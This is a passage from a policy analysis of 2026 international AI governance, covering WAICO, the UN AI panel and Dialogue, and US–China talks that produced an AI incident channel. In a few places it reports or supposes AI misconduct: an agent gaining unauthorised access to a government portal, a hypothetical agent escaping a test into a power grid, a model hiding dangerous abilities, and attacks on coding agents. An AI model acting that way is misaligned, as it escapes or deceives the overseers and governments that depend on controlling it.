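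Singapore has not decided whether to join WAICO. In September its minister for digital development told parliament that the country had received an invitation and would consider it alongside its other commitments, and that ASEAN had no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica (MDDI (2026)). Singapore already belongs to Pax Silica. The minister said that joining any initiative depended on its objectives and its fit with Singapore's existing work, and that one-to-one comparisons between initiatives weren't very meaningful.

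Other countries in the region also want to work with both the United States and China. Malaysia and Indonesia joined WAICO and have stayed out of Pax Silica. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) argues that ASEAN members can draw on American and Chinese technology "to a surprising degree". These countries join a Chinese-led body partly to improve their bargaining position, and their membership is weak evidence of what they think AI is for.

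### What members have agreed to

China's government describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). The founding agreement covers its purposes, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Three days after the signing, Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* ("World AI Cooperation Organization to focus on three areas of work") set out the priorities:

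1. Capacity building, through training, technical cooperation and joint research.
2. Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, promoting AI Plus and building open-source projects together.
3. Supporting the UN and its goals for digital cooperation and sustainable development.

Safety is part of WAICO's stated aim, but none of its three priorities is a safety programme. Xinhua assured members that joining would place no "unnecessary constraints" on their AI development and wouldn't affect their cooperation with third parties. This probably helped to recruit countries that were worried about American displeasure or foreign rules, since they could join without giving much up. But starting with a promise to demand little will make it harder for WAICO to introduce safety duties later.

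Some Chinese analysts expect more of WAICO. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, published by China Policy, summarises an analysis by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which says that WAICO will coordinate rules on classifying the risks of large models, run a fund for training and computing power, and organise joint responses to cross-border AI attacks. Such a response system would be close to an incident channel with 38 members. But the official accounts mention neither the fund nor the response system, and Blablová found little information about WAICO's funding or how it would function, so these look more like hopes than actual powers. An Indian analysis, CLAWS (2026), calls WAICO's immediate powers modest but considers it China's most serious attempt yet to write technology rules that others will follow.

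Xi's own pledges are more definite. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. It will also develop cooperation centres with six groupings, including ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. If China spread the training places evenly over a hundred countries, each would get about ten a year. That could help a small ministry, but it won't be enough to build an AI industry.

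The main public step since August has been ratification. China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Xinhua also reported that three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first member to ratify, and promised to focus on capacity building for the Global South and to get the organisation operating. The Next Web had reported in August that WAICO had set up a secretariat, so the secretariat may have existed well before it had much work.

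### Whether bundling keeps Washington out

The simplest complaint about bundling is that the United States can't get China's safety terms without also accepting Beijing's development programme and leadership. In the invented numbers, the superintelligence-seeking state gained 5 from an incident channel and lost 1. If getting the channel required joining its rival's organisation, and the state thought this would raise the rival's standing by 5 and counted that as a loss, its losses would total 6, more than its gain of 5, and it would refuse.

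American officials worry about a rival forum. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June, warning them against "duplicative initiatives" and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web reported in August that the draft was undated and unsent and mentioned neither China nor WAICO. Still, it is hard to think of an initiative other than WAICO that would have prompted the letter that summer.

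Their worry is partly commercial. Chatham House says users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, while The Next Web puts the figure at three billion in six months. Both figures are far above the 418 million downloads The Next Web gives for Google's Gemma models. Blablová thinks Chinese standards may spread more through these models and the infrastructure around them than through any document. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, told CEIAS that WAICO can succeed without replacing existing forums. It only has to make China's approach seem normal, and its members can then promote that approach elsewhere. On this view, the United States would help China by signing a WAICO safety text, even if the text itself were sensible.

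The United States, however, supports development aid for AI. It endorsed capacity building at Bletchley and the spread of AI's benefits in New Delhi, and it offers poorer countries finance for American AI. It could probably have accepted the same training places and cooperation centres if another government had proposed them. It would object to China's leadership and to the criticism of technology barriers. These objections have more to do with rivalry than with a disagreement about what AI is for.

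Separating safety from the rest of the plan might not bring the United States in either. Washington strongly objected to the UN's scientific panel on AI, as reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), although the panel studies AI's effects and risks and offers no training places. At the UN dialogue in July, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the administration totally rejects global governance, so it would probably turn down a pure safety text from Shanghai too, though bundling gives it more reasons to refuse.

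### Development as the price of participation

Defenders of the bundle say most governments would never come to a meeting about safety alone. Evidence from WAICO's members is consistent with this. When Ethiopia joined, its technology ministry spoke of a "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation" (Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026)). It mentioned safety only in describing WAICO's official aim. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", which leaves open whether it does.

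*人工智能全球治理重在行动* ("Global AI governance depends on action"), published in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily in November, argued that governance was lagging behind the technology and that developing countries were seriously under-represented in it. Guterres had made a similar case in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

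If China is offering development help in exchange for cooperation on safety, though, it should be getting safety commitments in return. So far it has gained members and goodwill, but no known safety commitments. Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general, without asking them to report accidents or test models in return. The plan covers both safety and development but makes neither conditional on the other. A conditional bargain would look more like the ozone treaty, which gave developing countries money to help them phase out harmful chemicals.

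Because this connection is loose, most of the safety clauses would still make sense if governments dropped the rest of the plan.

| Safety clause | Could it stand alone? | What it could become |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and emergency response (action 10) | Yes | An incident channel |
| Testing and evaluation (action 10) | Yes, once governments agree on methods | A shared testing practice |
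| Risk assessment and tiers (action 10) | Yes, and each country can do it at home | National rules with common definitions |
| Mutual recognition of safety assessments (action 12) | Partly; the plan offers it as help for developing countries | A shared testing practice tied to trade |
| Safety guidelines for open-source communities (action 5) | No, because they assume that companies keep releasing open models | Industry guidance |

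If most countries take part mainly for help with development, a separate agreement containing only the safety clauses would give them little reason to join. This would not harm an incident channel between Washington and Beijing, which needs only two members. It would matter more for mutual recognition and for reporting accidents with downloaded models, because those accidents can happen in any country where people use the models. The same clauses may therefore need to appear in both a bilateral deal without a development programme and a wider agreement with one.

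Beijing doesn't seem to insist on keeping the package together. Two months after WAICO's founding, Chinese officials were discussing an AI alert system directly with the Americans, and there is no sign that they made it depend on US membership. The Zhongjiao institute has made one of the strongest Chinese statements that the two visions clash, describing the differences as ones of underlying philosophy and of what each country is developing AI for. Yet the same statement lists six areas where the two could still work together, including the most dangerous uses of AI, such as models that help people make biological weapons.

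Other Chinese documents again combine safety with development. An action plan on AI ethics, released in Shanghai the day after the WAICO signing, calls for risk-based regulation, research on making AI explainable, and capacity building in developing countries (CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*). Beijing seems to prefer this combination in public and with a large audience, but it may accept a narrower agreement in a private negotiation.

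The greater difficulty with adopting action 10 separately from the rest of the plan is its lack of detail. If American and Chinese negotiators adopted its clause on emergency response, they would still have to decide which events count as emergencies, which office responds, and how quickly. They would also have to agree on what the ambiguous term "controllability" means.

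## Sovereignty and the United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

In its action plan, China named the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The United States and China had already supported each other's AI resolutions there in 2024. On March 21, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports 123 other co-sponsors, including China. On July 1, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity building, which had more than 140 sponsors, according to Fortune (2024). Both resolutions were non-binding and passed by consensus, without a vote.

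American support for the Chinese resolution was less formal. The draft of June 25, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), lists sponsors such as Algeria, Cuba, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States. The United States may have added its name later, as the list grew. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans for their positive role. Fu called the two resolutions complementary, saying the American one was "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity building.

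The United States and China could back each other's resolutions partly because neither had to give anything up. The American drafters had also made room for other visions of AI's purpose. Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, notes that they wanted AI systems to benefit sustainable development for all, which gave poorer countries a reason to support a text about safety. China may also have co-sponsored the American text expecting a favour in return, and three months later the United States backed China's resolution. As with the summit declarations, this is little evidence of whether the two would accept anything more demanding.

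### A panel of scientists and a yearly meeting

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies in a single resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and publish a report each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of up to two days, held in Geneva or New York, where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither body can make rules or inspect AI laboratories.

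The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who signed all four IDAIS statements, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

Military AI is largely outside this work. Guterres told delegates in Geneva that the Dialogue "is about civilian AI", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The panel's first report has seven subject areas, none of them warfare. This limit makes it easier for states to take part, because they don't have to discuss their weapons. But it leaves out one of the clearest shared hazards, that a government could mistake another country's AI accident for an attack. Guterres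 admitted that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military use, since armies use the same chips and models as civilians, and he called for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control. States are negotiating about those weapons elsewhere.

| Date | Decision | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Consensus | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
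| July 2024 | Capacity building | Consensus | Let it pass | Proposed it |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | Consensus | Let it pass | Let it pass |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Against | In favour |

### Why the United States voted against the panel

The American delegation let the AI resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, although it could have forced one. That same morning, it forced a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states and lost by 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later, it demanded a recorded vote on the AI panel's members. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel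 but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American representative began her objection "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

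A panel that summarises published research takes nothing away from American sovereignty. In terms of the signing condition, the AI benefit forgone is close to zero. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel's reports could lead to. As a precedent, the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. The American remark about strategic competition also suggests that Washington was thinking about its lead in AI as much as its independence. Washington did not block the panel in 2025 but opposed it in 2026. Trump was in office both times, so a change of president can't explain the shift. Washington objected to the panel "as currently constituted", so the choice of members may have mattered, though the representative's other complaints applied to any such panel.

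The vote on the UN's scientific panel on AI suggests that a sovereignty vision does not make governments hostile to common institutions, since many more would otherwise have voted no. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries. The EU, which wants its own chips and cloud computing, welcomed the panel. So did the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, which had stressed sovereignty when the Assembly created the panel and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

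Supporters still tried to influence the panel's work. China's representative wanted it to treat capacity building as a "core issue". Britain's representative asked the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Publishing them would make it harder for any government, including China's, to steer the conclusions.

### What the first Dialogue produced

All 193 UN members could attend the first Dialogue in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States took part despite its vote. Its speaker, White House adviser Katie Strickland, said AI's benefits depended on widespread adoption. She called voluntary cooperation between government and industry "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges, according to the transcript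 in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

The panel presented a preliminary report that its members had written in about six weeks. Bengio told delegates that there were still no technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. One working group found that safety checks relied on developers' goodwill instead of rigorous outside audits. Another cited studies in which attacks on AI coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because they included only what all 40 members could accept.

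It is encouraging that 40 experts from every region agreed on so much so quickly, but they made no policy recommendations. According to Brookings, the co-chairs thought that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel can therefore help governments recognise the same dangers, but governments still have the harder task of deciding what to do about them.

Guterres recommended common minimum standards for the most advanced systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge for companies and promised to send the Assembly a plan for a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and computing power. By then, more than 20 countries had nominated research or training centres to a UN-supported network for capacity building. Senegal's minister, who spoke for the network, listed centres in countries as different as China, Germany, India,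 Japan and Saudi Arabia.

The Dialogue produced no safety agreement, and its co-chairs published a summary of the discussion instead of a negotiated text. Governments decided nothing there, although India's minister called it "a deciding forum". Bahrain announced exploratory work towards a study of a global AI treaty. At a Brookings discussion later that month, some participants saw the Geneva talks as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found them too abstract. The Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

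### Sovereignty as a reason to cooperate

When the American representative invoked sovereignty, she meant freedom from outside authority. Most of the ministers who raised the subject in Geneva meant the capacity to build, choose and govern AI themselves. Malawi, for example, is already free to pass any AI law, but its minister complained that it lacked the computing power, reliable electricity and expertise to govern AI well.

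Governments with this second concern have good reasons to join a common body. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and a co-chair of the Dialogue, said at a press conference that many states had been "eager to finally have a say" (United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026)). Unlike the G7, the UN gives small countries a seat even if they have not built an AI model.

Dependence on foreign AI also gives countries an interest in its safety. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that poorer countries could entrench their reliance on outside systems, including some trained on those countries' own data. Kenya's minister feared that the Global South would bear "risks and harms they did not create". Ressa gave an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "intravenous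 antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A developer in California might never notice that mistake, and Ressa told the ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit these systems.

Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, drew the strongest conclusion from this. He wanted small states to have "sovereign capability" so that they would not become "mere consumers of technologies designed elsewhere". He also wanted legal rules that countries could enforce at the national level and above. "Voluntary principles are important, but they are not enough," he said. This is almost the opposite of the American position. His two demands are consistent, because a government that can't examine a foreign model loses little independence by letting an international body examine it, if it has some say over that body.

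The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which China supports, took a similar position. Its speaker, Zambia's ambassador, defended each country's "technological sovereignty" and called on governments to share risk assessment tools and safety testing data. But she also urged states not to take unilateral economic measures that break international law. The US government would probably read that as criticism of its sanctions and export controls, so it could more easily accept the testing proposal if that were made separately.

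### Sovereignty as a reason to refuse

The same wish for independence can make a government reluctant to share information. Mali's minister, speaking through an interpreter, said poorer countries have a "sovereign right" over the collection, storage and analysis of their data, and called this a matter of dignity. Pakistan's minister called data a national asset that the state holds in trust for its people, and summed up the policy as "sovereignty by default". Civil society groups from the Global South have also rejected a single set of rules for moving data across borders, according to CADE.

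A government that keeps its data to itself could hinder safety work. If a foreign model gave dangerous advice in a Malian hospital, investigators might need the patients' records to find out why. The panel also has the least evidence about the people most exposed to harm, because researchers have concentrated on a few countries and languages. Withholding data could leave the panel with even less evidence about the harms to that government's own citizens.

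But the main complaint is that foreign companies profit from other countries' data, and an agreement could deal with that separately. It could let investigators examine records after an accident while forbidding anyone to train a model on them. The records might not even need to leave the country. One speaker in Geneva recommended federated computing, in which outsiders run their calculations where the data is stored instead of copying it. She had health care and finance in mind, but investigators could use the same method.

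A harder objection is that safety rules could keep latecomers behind. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, argued for "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said that his country lacked scale but had to meet the same high standards as everyone else, and so faced "an impossible choice" between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind.

This objection is more serious for some rules than for others. If every hospital that uses AI must employ qualified auditors, a rich country can comply much sooner than Malawi can. Help with training auditors and a longer deadline would be a fair response, and Chad's minister asked for cooperation that takes account of each country's means. A limit on training the most powerful models is different, since Malawi won't be training one soon. Delaying such a limit until every country had enough capacity would mostly benefit the companies already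 ahead. Latecomers could still reasonably fear a limit that permanently kept them behind.

Foreign inspection would also affect countries very unevenly. According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Inspectors enforcing a training limit would therefore spend most of their time in those two countries. The Maldives might object to inspections on principle, but it would have little to inspect. This distribution will change as more states build large data centres of their own. Saudi Arabia, for instance, told the Dialogue that it aims to reach six gigawatts of capacity within a few years. The pursuit of sovereign AI could thus gradually increase the number of governments with data centres they don't want inspected.

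Guterres did not propose inspectors, so the Dialogue did not test how governments would respond to them. It did show that many oppose uniform laws. Costa Rica's minister said countries should not have to adopt the same laws or institutions. The Dutch minister wanted common standards for safety and human rights but not "one rulebook for the world". Many speakers preferred interoperability, meaning that national rules differ but work together. For example, governments could agree on how to test a model and each decide what to do with the result.

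However, when countries are completely free to write separate rules, small countries bear much of the burden. Rwanda's minister complained that African companies struggle to expand abroad "when every market has a different rulebook". At a meeting in Kigali in 2025, 49 African countries had adopted a common declaration on AI. These governments value their independence, but they will accept common rules that they help write and expect to benefit from.

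Even so, an agreement among the other 191 members would leave out the countries with about 90% of that computing power. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September 2026 unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

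## The US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have also negotiated directly about AI. Between May 2024 and November 2026 they reached one agreement more demanding than a joint statement: a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments published it under different names.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Brookings says the talks focused on military uses of AI, whereas Singer recalls a clash between extreme risks and export controls. Both descriptions may be accurate, since American technical experts and Chinese diplomats could easily have come away with different ideas of what the talks were about. The two sides issued no joint text and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

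Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on one point, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded the agreement. It required very little of either country. Washington had already made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, and neither Washington nor Beijing had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. The leaders did not arrange for anyone to examine the other side's command systems, so the result was only a joint statement. The statement was at least clear, since most people would agree on what a nuclear weapon is and what it means to decide to use one.

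### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026, and their governments gave different accounts of the result. On May 17, the White House published a fact sheet about "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations describes its contents in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*. Liu's list includes aircraft orders, farm purchases, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but not an AI dialogue. Two days after the fact sheet was published, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said in response to a question that the leaders had agreed to hold such a dialogue (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

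The White House probably stayed silent with voters in mind. Liu had expected Trump to look for visible results before the midterm elections, and an order for 200 Boeing aircraft is easier to present to voters as a result than a plan to hold a meeting. The silence does not necessarily mean that only Beijing cared about AI safety, since Bessent had proposed his protocol on non-state actors at about the same time.

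Beijing's interest was fairly new. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in a DigiChina forum on the summit, thinks Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos was part of the reason. Chinese officials first treated the model's abilities as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They later began to worry that American companies would keep powerful hacking tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this gave China an incentive to support common practices on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

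This concern involves both a shared hazard and a fear of relative gains. A warning line helps once an attack is under way, but it doesn't give China the tools to find and repair the flaws in its own networks before an attack. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggested in the same forum that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella for defensive uses" of such models. The two governments did not agree to any such arrangement that autumn.

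### Two texts from one summit

The first AI talks of Trump's presidency took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led them, according to China's state broadcaster. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Each side now sent its chief trade negotiator, which solved one of the problems in Geneva. The arrangement also put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, which makes bundling the two more likely.

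On September 24, the day he received Xi, Trump played down what would follow, saying of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi took a slightly different position, telling Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

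The White House released its account of the visit on Friday, September 25. The Chinese government released a list of eight outcomes the next day, published in English in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh outcome concerns AI.

| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
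| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes | Not among the eight outcomes |

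The sentences match so closely that the negotiators almost certainly worked from a shared English draft. Two of the differences are small. The Americans treated the dialogue as already established, while the Chinese recorded an agreement to establish it. The deadlines also differ, but an exchange held in November would meet both.

The name matters more, because the White House also said both leaders had agreed on it (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). If Xi did agree, his foreign ministry ignored the agreement within a day. The most likely explanation is that Beijing had little political reason to adopt a name that Trump had invented, especially one that suggests the race has a finishing line. Translation can't explain it, since the ministry was writing in English and had had the American text for several hours. Chinese also has a word for superintelligence,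 as the *People's Daily* headline in January showed.

The two names are probably harmless for now, because they refer to the same systems. An official in Beijing who received a message about an "SI incident" would know what it was about. This could change if Kratsios proposed a narrower definition and Congress passed it into law. The American channel would then cover only the most advanced systems, while the Chinese one would still cover all of them.

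At the Beijing summit, both governments had said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu found that they meant different things by it. Washington mostly wanted predictable trade, while Beijing also wanted respect for its "core interests", including Taiwan. Governments can go a long time without noticing this kind of mismatch, which makes it harder to deal with than an obvious one like SI and AI, which somebody is bound to ask about.

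### What would count as an incident

A more serious problem is that both governments used the word "incident" without explaining what it means. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other.

Earlier statements by the two sides give some idea of what they had in mind. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the Americans proposed an alert system before the summit for AI incidents that count as national security threats, which is a test of severity. Xi spoke of misuse and malicious use, which is closer to a test of intent. Neither was offering a definition for the channel, but applying the two tests to hypothetical cases shows where officials might disagree.

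| Event | Is it a threat to national security? | Is it misuse or malicious use? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes from a company's test and enters a foreign power grid | Yes | Unclear, because nobody intended it |
| Criminals use a downloaded model to shut down one city's hospitals | Perhaps, depending on the scale | Yes |
| People abroad spread AI-made videos attacking a government | Washington would probably say no | Beijing would probably say yes |
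| A company finds that its unreleased model hides dangerous abilities | Perhaps | No |

The channel would be most useful in the first case, where an accident could look like an attack. Xi's wording fits that case least well, but he has also said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, so Beijing would probably want the call. The videos are a harder case, because Washington might not answer a Chinese official who reported some. The two governments would still disagree about speech even if they used the same name for the technology.

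The September texts also don't mention companies, though a channel between governments depends on companies reporting incidents quickly to their own government. That June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and according to Information Age, the Australian government did not learn of it until September. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials could not have warned Beijing about an incident they didn't know about.

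Calls might also go unanswered, because channels between the two countries have tended to fail in the crises they were designed for. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The governments said in September that their militaries would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Until they do, it will be unclear which line an officer should use in a crisis caused by a military AI system.

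### Agreeing on a channel while dismissing the danger

On September 14, eleven days before the White House announced the channel, Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax." ChinaTechNews reports that he also called it a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China in the AI race. Chinese state-backed media made the opposite accusation, calling Dario Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

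They agreed on the channel anyway, which is good evidence for the shared-danger argument at this level. A president who thinks the risk of extinction from AI is a hoax can still want to know why a power station has shut down. Both sides wanted to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, and they could agree on that without sharing a view on whether AI might one day escape human control.

Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reason was mainly rivalry, and the channel shouldn't be read as a sign that he shared Amodei's fears. Kratsios gave a different reason, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A channel between two governments satisfied both men because it doesn't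 slow American laboratories or create an international body.

The channel was also convenient to announce. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, 2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, and the two leaders, who had planned four meetings in one year, needed something new to report from each. They probably chose the channel partly because it required little of them, but that doesn't make it useless. Its value will depend on whether officials appoint people to run it, and by early December neither government appears to have publicly named an office or agreed on a message format.

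### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations before the third summit in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the new dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange could lead to a shared testing practice, the next level above an incident channel, but Bessent did not say whether it would go beyond conversation.

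Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced tighter restrictions on advanced AI chips. Three American statements about AI that are hard to reconcile came out of the meeting.

The first was Trump's, in an interview with NBC. He said the leaders thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails" on super intelligence, but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Eight weeks earlier he had wanted to leave everything exactly where it was, so his tone had changed, though it's much less certain that his policy had.

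In a contrasting statement the same day, Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed strong regulation meant to control super intelligence and would not allow it. Bloomberg quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means measures that governments or companies adopt by choice and "regulation" means rules that a public authority enforces. Kratsios made a similar distinction in New Delhi when he rejected global governance and then endorsed a voluntary declaration.

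Only Bessent gave definite details. On November 20 he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with superintelligence, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said the rule had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he called an American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

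This goes further than the Lima statement by covering all major military operations instead of only nuclear ones, but it is weaker in replacing human control with human involvement. An officer who approves a computer's list of a thousand targets in a minute is involved, but few people would say the officer is in control. Bessent also moved between "any military decisions" and "major" actions, leaving it unclear whether the rule would cover a single drone or only an invasion.

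The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports one joint decision on the overall relationship, which was to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability. Xinhua's Russian-language report contains a single sentence on AI, in which Xi called on the two countries to strengthen contacts and coordination, prevent the risks of AI, and ensure that it always remains under human control. The sentence does not mention guardrails or armed forces, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's own appeal, not as an agreement between the leaders. Immediately afterwards, Xi warned that Washington must handle Taiwan correctly to avoid serious upheaval in the relationship.

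Xi's words are consistent with Bessent's, since somebody who wants AI always under human control presumably wants that in wartime too. But Beijing has not clearly committed in public to the rule Bessent described. In 2024 both governments recorded the same sentence, whereas in 2026 the United States described a specific commitment and China described a principle.

It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted their discussions there as the session. If so, they have published nothing about the testing practices he expected them to share.

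### How far up the ladder the talks have reached

| Meeting | Result on AI | Who described it | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Both, separately | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both | Joint statement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan to hold a dialogue | China first | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both, under different names | Incident channel, agreed but not known to be working |
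| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | None, since nobody defined them |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent in detail; Xi only in general terms | At most a joint statement |

The content of the military rule belongs near the top of the ladder, because a government that followed it would have to give up some weapons and tactics. But the rule ranks at the bottom in form, because nobody has written it down and nobody can inspect compliance, so a state can accept it without expecting to lose anything. If negotiators tried to turn it into a real limit, both armed forces would want to know what counts as "major", and they would soon disagree about automatic defences against fast cyberattacks.

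### What the visions did and did not prevent

Different visions of AI's purpose did not prevent the one practical agreement. The American president says that whoever wins super intelligence wins, while the Chinese government mainly promotes AI's use in industry, but both wanted an incident channel, as did the two states in the hypothetical negotiation.

The history also counts against the idea that governments cooperate more when they talk about danger in similar ways. The Biden administration took AI's risks more seriously than Trump did, and it had endorsed the Bletchley warning alongside China six months before Geneva. Yet its talks with Beijing led to one sentence about nuclear weapons. The channel came under Trump, who called the gravest warnings a hoax. Between the Geneva talks and the channel, models had become much better at finding security flaws, AI agents had broken into real systems,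 and Beijing had begun to worry about its own networks. These events seem to have done more to bring about the channel than shared beliefs did. Higher-ranking negotiators also helped.

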